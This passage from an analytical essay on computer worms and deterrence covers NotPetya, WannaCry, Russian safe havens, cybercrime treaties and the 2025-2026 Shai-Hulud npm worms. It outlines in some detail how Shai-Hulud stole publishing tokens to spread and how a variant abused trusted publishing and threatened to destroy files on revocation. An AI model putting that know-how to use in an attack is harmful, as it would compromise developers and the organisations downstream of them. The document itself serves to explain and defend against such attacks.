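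Nobody knows how many computers NotPetya infected. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*, but that must be far too low because Maersk alone lost more than twice as many. Halstead and Righetti's figure of about 670,000 is based on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine.

### The argument from uncontrolled spread

A penalty can deter people only from harm they expect to cause, and worm writers such as Morris and de Guzman badly misjudged how far their worms would spread.

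Suppose a court would impose one year in prison for a worm that stays small and ten years for one that spreads around the world. An author who sees only a 1% chance of worldwide spread expects this sentence if caught:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 years

If the true chance is 50%, he should expect 5.5 years. Raising the maximum to 20 years would increase the sentence he expects by only 9%, to 1.19 years, but would nearly double the sentence a well-informed author expects, to 10.5 years. Heavier penalties for large outbreaks therefore have the least effect on the authors most likely to cause one by mistake.

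Governments with professional programmers seem to have made similar mistakes:

- **NotPetya** spread only within networks, but multinational companies' networks crossed borders, and the worm hit many Russian firms.
- **WannaCry** may have escaped before its authors had finished it. Marcus Hutchins, who found its kill switch, inferred this from flaws in the code.
- **Stuxnet** reached tens of thousands of computers outside Iran despite its built-in limits on copying.

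A developer who discovers a mistake after releasing a worm may be unable to correct it, as Morris found. The developer of EternalRocks, a 2017 worm that used seven of the leaked NSA tools, did shut it down within weeks, after the press had noticed it. But EternalRocks carried no destructive payload, whereas NotPetya could ruin a company's computers before its developers could have learned that it had spread outside Ukraine.

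### How far the argument holds

Every worm author knows that he is releasing a worm, and Morris's case showed that this can be a crime even if he meant no damage. The argument therefore casts doubt on longer sentences for large outbreaks, but it does not show that a penalty for the release itself is useless.

The law also punishes recklessness, which broadly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An author who suspects his worm could get out of control has reason to fear the heavier penalty, even if he hopes it stays contained. His precautions could count against him, because a limit on copying suggests he knew about the danger. After decades of well-known outbreaks, few authors could credibly claim the possibility never occurred to them. Some will still trust their precautions too much, and recklessness laws do little to deter someone who sincerely believes he has removed the risk.

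Another reason for states to hold back is that a worm may damage their own companies or allies. At the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, researchers found a smaller worm, HermeticWizard, spreading a data-wiping program inside Ukrainian networks. It was probably Russian, but it caused nothing like NotPetya's worldwide damage. Halstead and Righetti, who say Russia has released no worms since NotPetya, suggest that fear of blowback is part of the reason. That fear may still explain why HermeticWizard did less damage, although Russia may also have lacked suitable exploits or preferred to save them for spying. North Korea has less to fear because few of its computers are connected to the Internet, but a worm could still harm China, its main trading partner.

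The attackers may also have expected NotPetya to leave Ukraine. Craig Williams, a security researcher at Cisco, told Greenberg that Russia knew how much international damage the worm would do and wanted to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine. The back door gives this view some support, because it collected the official registration number of every company whose accounts were in M.E.Doc. The attackers could have used those numbers to identify the subsidiaries of foreign firms and try to spare them. ESET does not report whether they spared anyone. Microsoft described M.E.Doc as popular in Russia too, and if so, even the damage to Russian firms was easy to predict.

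The worm's design suggests that the attackers wanted to limit its spread, because they could have made it scan the whole Internet, as WannaCry did, and chose not to. Microsoft considered it unclear whether they had intended such a wide impact. They most likely expected and accepted some damage abroad but underestimated how much there would be. If so, poor foresight only partly explains why the law failed to deter them. They also worked for a state that was not going to hand them over to a foreign court, so they would have had little reason to fear prison even if they had predicted the damage accurately.

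## Indictments, sanctions and safe havens

American prosecutors have named four Russian officers who they say helped write NotPetya. None of the four has faced a court, because they live in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The North Korean programmers whom the United States blames for WannaCry are also out of reach, as are some of the best-known Russian cybercriminals. Investigators did the difficult work of identifying suspects in all these cases, but *p*, the probability of punishment, stayed close to zero.

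### Why a known attacker can stay free

Extradition normally rests on a treaty, and the United States has none with Russia, China or North Korea. A government can still hand over a suspect as a favour, but Article 61 of the Russian constitution forbids this for Russian citizens. Russia has criminalised writing and spreading malware since 1997, so the dual criminality requirement that protected ILOVEYOU's author is not an obstacle there.

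A ban on extraditing citizens does not necessarily protect them from punishment. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, but a German court convicted Sven Jaschan over the Sasser worm. Chinese law contains a similar ban, and a Chinese court imprisoned the man who wrote the Panda worm. Russia could also try its own hackers for attacks abroad, but it is a safe haven because it usually chooses not to, as long as they leave Russian computers alone.

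The security company Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) uses leaked chats, criminal forums and Russian court cases to describe this arrangement. Criminals probably pay the security services for protection and sometimes supply them with stolen data. The protection depends on how useful the criminals are. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized servers and money belonging to Cryptex and two other services that laundered criminals' earnings. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. By contrast, members of the ransomware group Conti, some of whom had shared information with Russian intelligence, faced little more than brief detentions. Some of this evidence is weak, because criminals who boast of friends in the security services may be trying to impress their partners.

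Ransomware groups forbid their members to attack Russia and other former Soviet states. Recorded Future found that by 2025 they had extended the ban to China, India, Brazil and other countries on good terms with Russia. Patriotism may explain part of this, but the groups also know that Russian police can arrest them. They ignore an American maximum sentence of 20 years, but seem to take great care not to provoke police who can reach them. Conficker's check for a Ukrainian keyboard may have reflected the same caution.

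### Bogachev and Yakubets

Evgeniy Bogachev and Maksim Yakubets allegedly ran large botnets for years after the police learned who they were, though neither is known for writing a worm. Bogachev's botnet, GameOver Zeus, infected more than a million computers and caused losses of over $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive*. American grand juries indicted him in 2012 and again in 2014, shortly before the FBI and its partners disrupted the botnet.

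In February 2015 the United States offered up to $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest or conviction. Tucker reported for the Associated Press that the government turned to a bounty because it had failed to capture him in the ten months since his latest indictment. Microsoft's reward had exposed an unknown author, Jaschan, but the FBI already knew Bogachev's name and believed he was in Russia, so an informant could add little unless he planned to leave.

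He may also have been useful to the state. Fox-IT found in 2015 that someone had used part of his botnet to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for secret documents.

Yakubets had worked with Bogachev before founding his own group, Evil Corp, in Moscow in 2014. *Evil Corp* (2024), a history of the group by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes a family business that employed his father, brother and cousins and extorted at least $300 million. Before 2019, Russian intelligence gave the group spying and hacking tasks against NATO countries. Kharon's *Russian 'Evil Corp' Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged* reports the US Treasury's claim that Yakubets was working for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, by 2017 and had applied for a licence to handle classified material.

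In December 2019 the United States charged Yakubets, offered $5 million for his capture and imposed sanctions on 17 people and seven entities linked to the group. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former FSB officer, then used his influence to stop the Russian authorities from pursuing the group's senior members. One of them, Igor Turashev, was also among those sanctioned. In 2022 he and his company came third in a hacking contest organised by the Wagner mercenary group.

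The sanctions still hurt Evil Corp, because American companies may not pay anyone on the sanctions list and those that paid the group a ransom risked a penalty. The group gave up its Dridex malware and released ransomware under a series of new names to hide its involvement. Some of its members later rented ransomware from another group, LockBit. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) says that the harm attributed to Evil Corp has fallen significantly since 2019.

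The agency had supported the sanctions, so it was judging its own work. Yakubets and Turashev had already begun to fall out in mid-2019, months before the sanctions. One of the group's later attacks brought in $40 million, the largest known ransom at the time. But the disguises took time and money, and the group would hardly have bothered with them if the sanctions had made no difference.

### Suspects who left home

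Other suspects lost their protection by travelling, as Pyotr Levashov of the Kelihos botnet did when he went on holiday to Spain. Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian who had led an earlier bank-theft gang linked to Bogachev and Yakubets, stayed free for ten years after his American indictment. Swiss police arrested him in Geneva in 2022, and an American judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2024. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who sold stolen card numbers, received 27 years in prison after police in the Maldives detained him at an airport in 2014, even though the Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States.

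Suppose, for illustration, that each foreign trip carries a 5% risk of arrest. A suspect who travels once a year then has about a 40% chance of being arrested within ten years (1 − 0.95^10). He can cut this to zero by staying at home, so an indictment he knows about mostly restricts where he can live and travel. American prosecutors therefore often keep charges secret until they have made an arrest, even though publishing them would warn the public and other hackers.

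Even hackers imprisoned abroad may be freed early. Russia got Seleznev back in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, after he had served about ten years of a 27-year sentence. If hackers come to expect such exchanges, long sentences will deter them less.

### Russia's arrests in January 2022

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided the ransomware group REvil and detained 14 suspects. REvil had attacked thousands of companies the year before through the American software firm Kaseya. President Biden had earlier urged President Putin by phone to act against such groups, and the two countries seemed to be cooperating for a few weeks, until Russia invaded Ukraine.

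Only eight of the 14 are known to have faced charges, and they were convicted of offences involving stolen payment cards, not of the ransomware attacks. Four were sentenced in October 2024 to four and a half to six years, according to SecurityWeek. The other four were sentenced to five years each in June 2025 but were released immediately because the judge counted their time in custody, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Russian law generally counts a day in jail before trial as a day and a half of an ordinary prison sentence.

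The four REvil members whom Russia released in 2025 had spent nearly three and a half years behind bars, longer than most worm authors convicted by Western courts. Recorded Future understates this punishment when it cites the REvil cases as proof of Russian leniency and says that the men received suspended sentences. Their treatment was lenient only compared with that of Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil who carried out the Kaseya attack. Polish border officers arrested him in October 2021, Poland extradited him, and an American judge sentenced him to 13 years and seven months.

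The arrests show that Russia could find and jail ransomware suspects when it wanted to. It did so when it hoped for something from Washington, so police and prosecutors in other countries have little reason to count on its help.

### What the two conventions require

Two treaties are meant to make it harder for suspects to hide abroad. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia proposed, opened in Hanoi in October 2025.

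| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2004; 82 parties in June 2026 | Not in force; 95 signatories and 3 ratifications in late September 2026 |
| Extradition | Covers the listed offences if both countries punish them with at least a year in prison | Covers the listed offences if both countries punish them |
| Refusal because the suspect is a citizen | Allowed, but the country must then pass the case to its own prosecutors if asked | Same |
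| Electronic evidence | Countries must preserve data quickly on request and help to collect evidence of any crime | Similar duties, for the listed offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of four years or more |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| Russia, China and North Korea | Not parties | Signed but not ratified |

The figures for the older treaty come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A protocol that would let investigators request some customer data directly from foreign internet companies had 48 signatories but only four parties, one short of the five it needs to take effect. Many police forces also lack the powers to do what the treaty requires. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that by the end of 2025 only 54% of countries broadly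 had specific legal powers to secure electronic evidence.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 17 signatures to the newer treaty between July and late September 2026, including those of Canada, India and Indonesia. Signing does not bind a country to the treaty's duties, and the convention takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Seventy-two countries signed on the first weekend, and the Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, then predicted that 40 ratifications should not take long. Eleven months later, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified. Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) quotes a State Department spokesperson as saying that the United States "continues to review the treaty".

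Neither treaty would force Russia to extradite Bogachev. If Russia ratified the UN convention and the United States then asked for him, Russia could refuse because he is a citizen. It would have to send his case to its own prosecutors, but they could decide the evidence was too weak. Other countries would have little recourse. The convention lets a party take some disputes to the International Court of Justice, but all three countries that have ratified it opted out of that clause, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

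The treaties can do more about a suspect in a country that is willing to help but lacks the necessary law, as the Philippines did in 2000. Azerbaijan has declared that it will accept the UN convention as a legal basis for extradition, and Vietnam will accept it with countries that do the same. A hacker who travels abroad could then be extradited from more countries.

Human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object mainly to the UN convention's rules on evidence. A government can ask for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even one unrelated to hacking. Some countries punish homosexuality or criticism of the government that severely. The convention also leaves the limits on surveillance largely to each country's own law, so it adds little protection in countries where the law barely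 restrains the police.

The text lets a country refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. This could protect a dissident whose emails are on a server in Norway, but it would not help much if the server were in a country whose government shares the requesting government's attitudes.

### The charges over WannaCry and NotPetya

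When the attackers work for a government, enforcing the law against them would require that government to arrest its own staff. The United States and its allies have nevertheless responded to both worms with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | The United States publicly blames North Korea for WannaCry |
| February 2018 | Britain, the United States and several allies blame the Russian military for NotPetya |
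| March 2018 | The United States imposes sanctions on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, partly over NotPetya |
| September 2018 | American prosecutors publish a complaint against Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry and other attacks; the Treasury puts him and his employer under sanctions |
| July 2020 | The European Union imposes its first sanctions for cyber attacks, over both worms and two other operations |
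| October 2020 | An American grand jury indicts six GRU officers |
| February 2021 | American prosecutors publish an indictment of Park and two other North Koreans |

Park was a programmer at Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company with offices in China that also did ordinary programming for paying clients. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* explains how investigators connected his group to WannaCry. The worm shared code with the group's other malware, and the hackers had spread versions of it through servers they had used in earlier attacks. The same email accounts and false names also kept reappearing. The complaint also covers the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

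Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised international consequences. The Washington Times (2018) reported that President Putin's office denied the accusation.

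A month later, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* announced sanctions on five organisations and 19 people. NotPetya was only one of the reasons, and most of the people sanctioned had worked on Russian online propaganda aimed at American voters.

The European sanctions came three years after the attacks. They ban the people listed from entering the EU, freeze any assets they hold there and forbid Europeans to give them money. Alston & Bird's *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime* identifies two of the three organisations on the list as Chosun Expo and GRU Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm.

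All six GRU officers in the 2020 indictment belonged to that unit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says that four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of NotPetya. The other two had worked on different attacks, though prosecutors charged all six with every count. One victim was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, which lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. The most serious charge carried a maximum sentence of 27 years.

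### What the same groups did next

None of the nine men in the two indictments is publicly known to be under arrest. In 2021, however, an American judge sentenced Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian money launderer, to 11 years and eight months in prison. He had organised teams to launder the proceeds of North Korean bank thefts, and the sentence also covered other frauds. Payment processors were also convicted in the earlier scareware case linked to Conficker.

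Unit 74455 continued its attacks after the joint accusation over NotPetya in February 2018. Two months later it targeted the laboratories investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and in 2019 it defaced a large number of Georgian websites. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers and Ukrainian officials blamed the unit for a power cut that October and for an attack in December 2023 that disconnected Ukraine's largest mobile network. In January 2026 ESET tentatively linked Sandworm to a December 2025 attempt to wipe computers at Polish energy sites, though Poland's own computer emergency team suspected a different Russian group.

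North Korea's hackers concentrated on theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) describes several thefts after the charges against Park became public, including $6.1 million from a Pakistani bank the following month and $11.8 million from a New York company in August 2020. The FBI recovered about $1.9 million of the New York company's money. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is more than the total the 2021 indictment accused the three men of trying to steal or extort.

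### Did the charges and sanctions achieve anything?

Critics conclude from this record that indictments of foreign officers are mostly symbolic. An officer who has no money in Europe loses nothing if the EU freezes his assets, and he may gain standing at home. North Korea needs the income from theft, so the rewards for its hackers rose while the risk stayed the same.

Defenders reply that arrests are the wrong measure. The nine men cannot safely visit most of the world for the rest of their lives, which matters more to people who have worked abroad, such as the three programmers whom North Korea had at times stationed in China and Russia. The published evidence also lets other governments impose sanctions without repeating the investigation and helps companies recognise the group's tools. The European External Action Service's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020)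 says that such measures have a "deterrent and dissuasive effect", but gives no evidence for it.

The most interesting argument for deterrence is that neither state has released another worm on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya. One can estimate how surprising this is. The two countries released two such worms in the 19 years from 1999 to 2017, or about 0.105 a year. If that rate had stayed the same and the worms had arrived at random, the chance of seeing none in the 9.4 years since NotPetya would be:

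e^(−0.105 × 9.4) ≈ 37%

The long gap is therefore weak evidence that anything changed. It is even weaker if the two worms are counted as one event, because both depended on the same leak of NSA exploits. The chance of no further event then rises to about 61%.

Halstead and Righetti's account suggests another explanation. They consider access to powerful exploits the main obstacle to such worms, and no comparable collection has leaked since 2017. Attackers may also fear harming their own side. Both explanations fit the record better than a general fear of sanctions, which should have reduced other attacks as well. Deterrence may still have worked more narrowly. Western governments had condemned NotPetya above all for spreading indiscriminately, so Russia may have concluded that it could keep attacking Ukraine with few consequences if it avoided paralysing companies elsewhere.

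## Shai-Hulud: worms in software package registries since 2025

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading among software developers through npm, an online library of ready-made code. The worm stole the credentials developers use to publish their code, then published infected versions of their work under their names, all without exploiting a software flaw. New waves continued until at least October 2026, even after Australian police had arrested two alleged members of the group blamed for the worm.

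### How one stolen token infects other developers

Programmers build most software partly from packages, pieces of code that other people have written and shared. A package registry stores them for anyone to download. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, the programming language most websites use. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, calls it the largest registry in the world, with more than 30,000 packages published a day. Most packages depend on others, so installing one can install dozens more. A package may also contain an install script, a small program that runs automatically during installation.

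Developers who publish by hand can confirm each new version with a second factor, such as a security key. Many companies instead publish automatically from a build server, a computer that assembles and tests their software. Nobody is there to provide a second factor, so the server uses a token, a string of characters that npm accepts as proof of identity. Anyone who copies the token can publish as its owner until it expires or npm cancels it.

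Shai-Hulud spread in a cycle:

1. A developer or build server installs an infected package, and its install script starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the computer for tokens and passwords and sends them to the attackers.
3. If it finds an npm token, it adds itself to the other packages the token's owner can publish and releases them as minor updates.
4. Other developers install the updates.

Shai-Hulud used stolen npm tokens to spread from one organisation to another, whereas NotPetya had used stolen passwords only to move within networks. Because somebody has to install an infected update, Shai-Hulud resembles ILOVEYOU, which users had to open, more than Slammer, which spread without any user action. However, build servers often install updates without anyone deciding to.

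### The first wave

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The company removed the infected packages and blocked uploads containing known parts of the malware. It called the removal "immediate" but did not say how long it took. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike was one of the victims.

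CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and GitHub both reported more than 500 infected packages. But SecurityWeek counted 195 packages, with more than 500 malicious versions between them, so their figure probably refers to versions.

Blocking uploads interrupted the cycle at its third step for every developer at once. But the block could only catch code that GitHub already knew about, and removing packages did not disable the tokens the worm had stolen. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) later warned that attackers could keep some of these tokens and start a new outbreak weeks or months afterwards.

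### The second wave

From mid-October 2025, GitHub shortened the lifetime of new tokens that could publish packages to seven days by default and 90 days at most (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). It also decided to cancel all "classic" tokens, an older kind with no expiry date. In early November, it scheduled the cancellation for 19 November (*npm security update*, 2025), but did not cancel them until 9 December.

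The second wave came between the original date and the postponed one. It began on 21 November, according to BeyondMachines, and researchers detected it three days later. Keeping to the original date would have helped only if the worm relied on classic tokens. The attackers may have hurried to use their tokens before the deadline.

In *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem*, published on 25 November 2025, New Zealand's NCSC reported almost 500 infected packages. Corgea's *Sha1-Hulud* cites a later count of more than 800, from the security company Koi. This version also published stolen credentials in new public repositories (online folders for code) on GitHub, where other criminals could copy them. Corgea lists over 25,000 such repositories but only 350 affected package maintainers, or about 70 repositories for each, so the repository count is a poor measure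 of how many people the worm reached.

The victims included Zapier, PostHog and Postman, whose software many companies use. According to Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025), their infected packages were available only temporarily. Their removal again stopped new installations.

### Imitators and new versions in 2026

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP attacked several widely used programming tools. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the attacks to a single unrevoked credential stolen from the build system of the security scanner Trivy.

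The source code of the worm's third version appeared online in May, so anyone could use it, as with Mirai. TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest attack with the code, measured by downloads of the infected packages. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, describes the contest as a way to recruit hackers and buy the access they obtained.

That month, attackers used one stolen token to publish 639 infected versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes, according to Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key*. That is about one version every two seconds, too fast for anyone to review by hand. On 19 May, npm cancelled every publishing token that could bypass two-factor authentication. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that some companies could not publish automatically until they had replaced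 their tokens.

Developers could still create new tokens of this kind, and in early August a variant called ChainDrop exploited them. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages and found that the worm checked whether each stolen npm token could publish without a second factor. The security company Aikido counted more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the 400 packages had two billion installations a month, but that is their normal traffic, not the number of infected computers.

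ChainDrop could also abuse trusted publishing, which GitHub recommends as a replacement for tokens. Trusted publishing gives a build server a short-lived credential. Attackers cannot save it for later, but a worm already running on the server can use it immediately. Microsoft warned that packages the worm published this way could carry valid proof of their origin.

*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found a known version of Shai-Hulud in four new npm releases, after a gap of 111 days. The gap began around when npm cancelled the tokens in May, so the cancellation may have stopped this version for a while, though it did not prevent ChainDrop.

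Later versions made revoking credentials risky. Microsoft found that ChainDrop could install a program that destroyed files if someone revoked a token it was monitoring. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) describes the same danger in October, when the worm infected the software company Tensorlake's official package. Victims therefore have to deal with the infected computer before revoking its tokens, which gives the attackers more time to use them.

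Removing an infected package from npm leaves copies elsewhere. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that published infected packages and also used them internally. When they rebuilt their systems from those packages, they risked reinfecting them.

### How quickly GitHub changed the rules

| Date | Event | Days after GitHub learned of the worm |
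|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | GitHub learns of the first wave | 0 |
| Mid-October 2025 | New publishing tokens last 90 days at most | About 30 |
| 24 November 2025 | Researchers detect the second wave | 71 |
| 9 December 2025 | GitHub cancels all classic tokens | 86 |
| 19 May 2026 | npm cancels publishing tokens that skip the second factor | 247 |
| 5 August 2026 | First news reports of ChainDrop | 325 |
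| January 2027 | Newer tokens of this kind lose the power to publish (planned) | At least 474 |

GitHub removed infected packages quickly but took months to change the rules that let the worm spread. The exception that lets automated publishing skip two-factor authentication has lasted longest. In a November 2025 notice, GitHub told developers that their build servers might need tokens that bypassed it.

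By the summer of 2026, GitHub had introduced several other defences. Version 12 of npm runs install scripts only if the user approves them. Developers can choose staged publishing, which holds back a new version until someone confirms it with a second factor. GitHub's Dependabot tool now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it as an update, except for security fixes.

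The delay works only if someone finds the malware within three days. Security companies can scan new releases without becoming victims, so the delay doesn't necessarily shift the risk to whoever installs first.

Together, these measures can let npm stop a worm without protecting every computer. As an example with invented figures, suppose 200 computers install a victim's infected packages before npm removes them, and 2% of those computers hold a token the worm can use. Each victim then leads to 200 × 0.02 = 4 more, and the outbreak grows. If three quarters of the computers wait long enough to avoid the infected version, only 50 install it, and each victim leads to one more. If npm's rules also halve the share with a usable token, each victim leads to 0.5 more on average, and the outbreak dies out.

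### The arrests in Perth

On 26 August 2026 police searched homes in and around Perth, Western Australia, and charged two men aged 21 and 23 with a combined 14 offences. The FBI called the younger man, Ruben Thomson, the alleged leader of TeamPCP. American prosecutors also announced an indictment against him, according to the Australian Computer Society. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that his Australian charges include altering data without authorisation and refusing to hand over passwords.

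Police estimate that the group's malware may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stolen over 500,000 credentials. They put the cost of repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. No conviction is publicly known.

The investigation began in April, after security companies alerted the Australian police and the FBI. Officers arrested the suspects about five months after the March attacks, much faster than in the Mirai case. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile. Krebs had known Thomson's identity since June and had been exchanging messages with him. The suspects' ages and the traces one of them left are similar to those of people who wrote worms in the early 2000s.

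It is less clear who started the 2025 outbreaks. Krebs attributes Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, but the FBI dated the attacks to March 2026 at the police press conference, according to ramimac.me's transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The arrests also may not have removed everyone involved. A Google analyst told Krebs that the group was a loose community of skilled individuals, and the FBI said it was investigating other people in several countries.

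Anyone with a copy of the code could have written ChainDrop. The worm shuts down on Russian-language computers. Its creators may have feared the Russian police, as Conficker's creators may have feared the Ukrainian police, or they may have copied a common precaution.

The arrests did not end the attacks, and infections followed in September and October. The arrests may still have discouraged some people, since the September case involved only four releases, compared with hundreds of packages in August. But GitHub had also tightened its rules that summer, and two months is too short to separate the effects.

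Australian police commander Graeme Marshall said it was rare to find such suspects in the country. Most are abroad, beyond the reach of an ordinary prosecution.

### One company in control

The worm spread mainly by using valid tokens, which npm accepted as designed, so no patch could have closed that route. Defenders had to change who could publish packages and for how long. The company that runs npm could make that change for every user, including those in countries that do not extradite hackers.

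Every infected npm package has to pass through the registry before it can reach other users. When GitHub cancelled the classic tokens, they all stopped working, whether or not their owners had noticed. Nobody had this kind of control over the Internet when Slammer spread. Tens of thousands of owners of vulnerable machines each had to install Microsoft's patch, and each network operator had to decide whether to block the worm's traffic.

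The same central position helps the worm, because npm delivers an infected update to everyone who requests it. It also makes GitHub's mistakes more harmful. GitHub says that wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day, so a person checks each detection by its malware scanner before the company acts. GitHub also introduced many of its new rules gradually to avoid breaking its customers' software.

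GitHub's control also ends at its own services. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac.me, 2026) reports that the March attackers moved between several registries, including PyPI, which serves the programming language Python. ChainDrop could hide in the settings of programming tools and start again without npm. Some of the new defences, such as blocking install scripts, protect only people who update npm's software on their computers.

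## Did punishment, patching or takedowns reduce worms?

The arrests in Perth did not stop Shai-Hulud, and no earlier arrest stopped a worm either. The table compares the main outbreaks.

| Worm | Patch released before the outbreak | Author identified | Anyone punished | What ended the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa, 1999 | No flaw to patch | Yes | 20 months in prison | Antivirus updates and blocked emails |
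| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | No flaw to patch | Yes | No | Antivirus updates and email shutdowns |
| Code Red, 2001 | 31 days | No | No | The worm's own timer, then slow patching |
| Slammer, 2003 | 185 days | No | No | A shortage of uninfected victims |
| Blaster, 2003 | 26 days | No | Only the author of a variant | Patching and clean-up |
| Sasser, 2004 | 17 days | Yes | Suspended sentence | Patching and clean-up |
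| Conficker, 2008 | 28 days | No | Nobody for the worm itself | Blocked domains cut off most machines; clean-up took years |
| Mirai, 2016 | None; it used factory-set passwords | Yes | Probation and community service | Nothing yet; others still use the code |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | Yes, according to US prosecutors | No | The kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 105 days, but it also used stolen passwords | Yes, according to US prosecutors | No | A shortage of uninfected machines on the networks it entered |
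| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | No flaw to patch | Police have charged two suspects | Not yet | GitHub's removals stopped single waves, but new ones followed |

Releasing a patch did not prevent an outbreak either. All seven worms that exploited a software flaw appeared after Microsoft had released a patch for that flaw, and protection depended on how many owners had installed it.

### Seventeen costly worms

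To see whether worms became rarer, Halstead and Righetti use a dataset of costly cyber attacks that Tom Johansmeyer, a cyber insurance specialist, published in 2024. Johansmeyer included an attack if it hit a significant number of companies and at least one public source put the damage above $800 million. He told Halstead and Righetti that more than 25 companies would certainly count as significant, and more than ten plausibly would.

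Seventeen of the 21 attacks were worms. Thirteen of these appeared from 1999 to 2004, or about 2.2 a year. Storm and Conficker followed in 2007 and 2008, and the only later ones were WannaCry and NotPetya. From 2005 to 2023, when the data end, the rate was about 0.2 a year, roughly a tenth of the earlier rate.

The damage figures are unreliable. The dataset gives $65 billion for Sobig and $67 billion for Mydoom. Johansmeyer took the higher figure where his sources disagreed, and he warns that they give almost no detail about their methods. Estimates of Sobig's cost at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One of the dataset's sources puts Melissa's damage above $1 billion, but David Smith admitted to a little over $80 million in his plea agreement.

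Many of the largest early damage estimates came from mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and had a commercial interest in publicity. Its figures imply that damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

These errors also affect the count, because the dataset includes an attack only if somebody claimed it caused more than $800 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time, but their own account of mi2g suggests it was worst in the early years. The list may therefore include early worms that would not have qualified later. It includes Mimail, which had about 21,000 known infections, but not Blaster, a far larger worm.

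Infection counts still suggest a real decline. Six of the 13 early worms each infected more than a million machines, a rate of one such worm a year. Only Storm and Conficker did so in the next 19 years, although far more computers were online.

### Four explanations for the decline

American and British law already punished the release of a worm when the 13 early worms appeared, so the law could explain the later drop in worms only if enforcement changed. Takedowns came too late to explain most of the drop, which happened before defenders began blocking Conficker's domains in 2009 and Waledac's in 2010.

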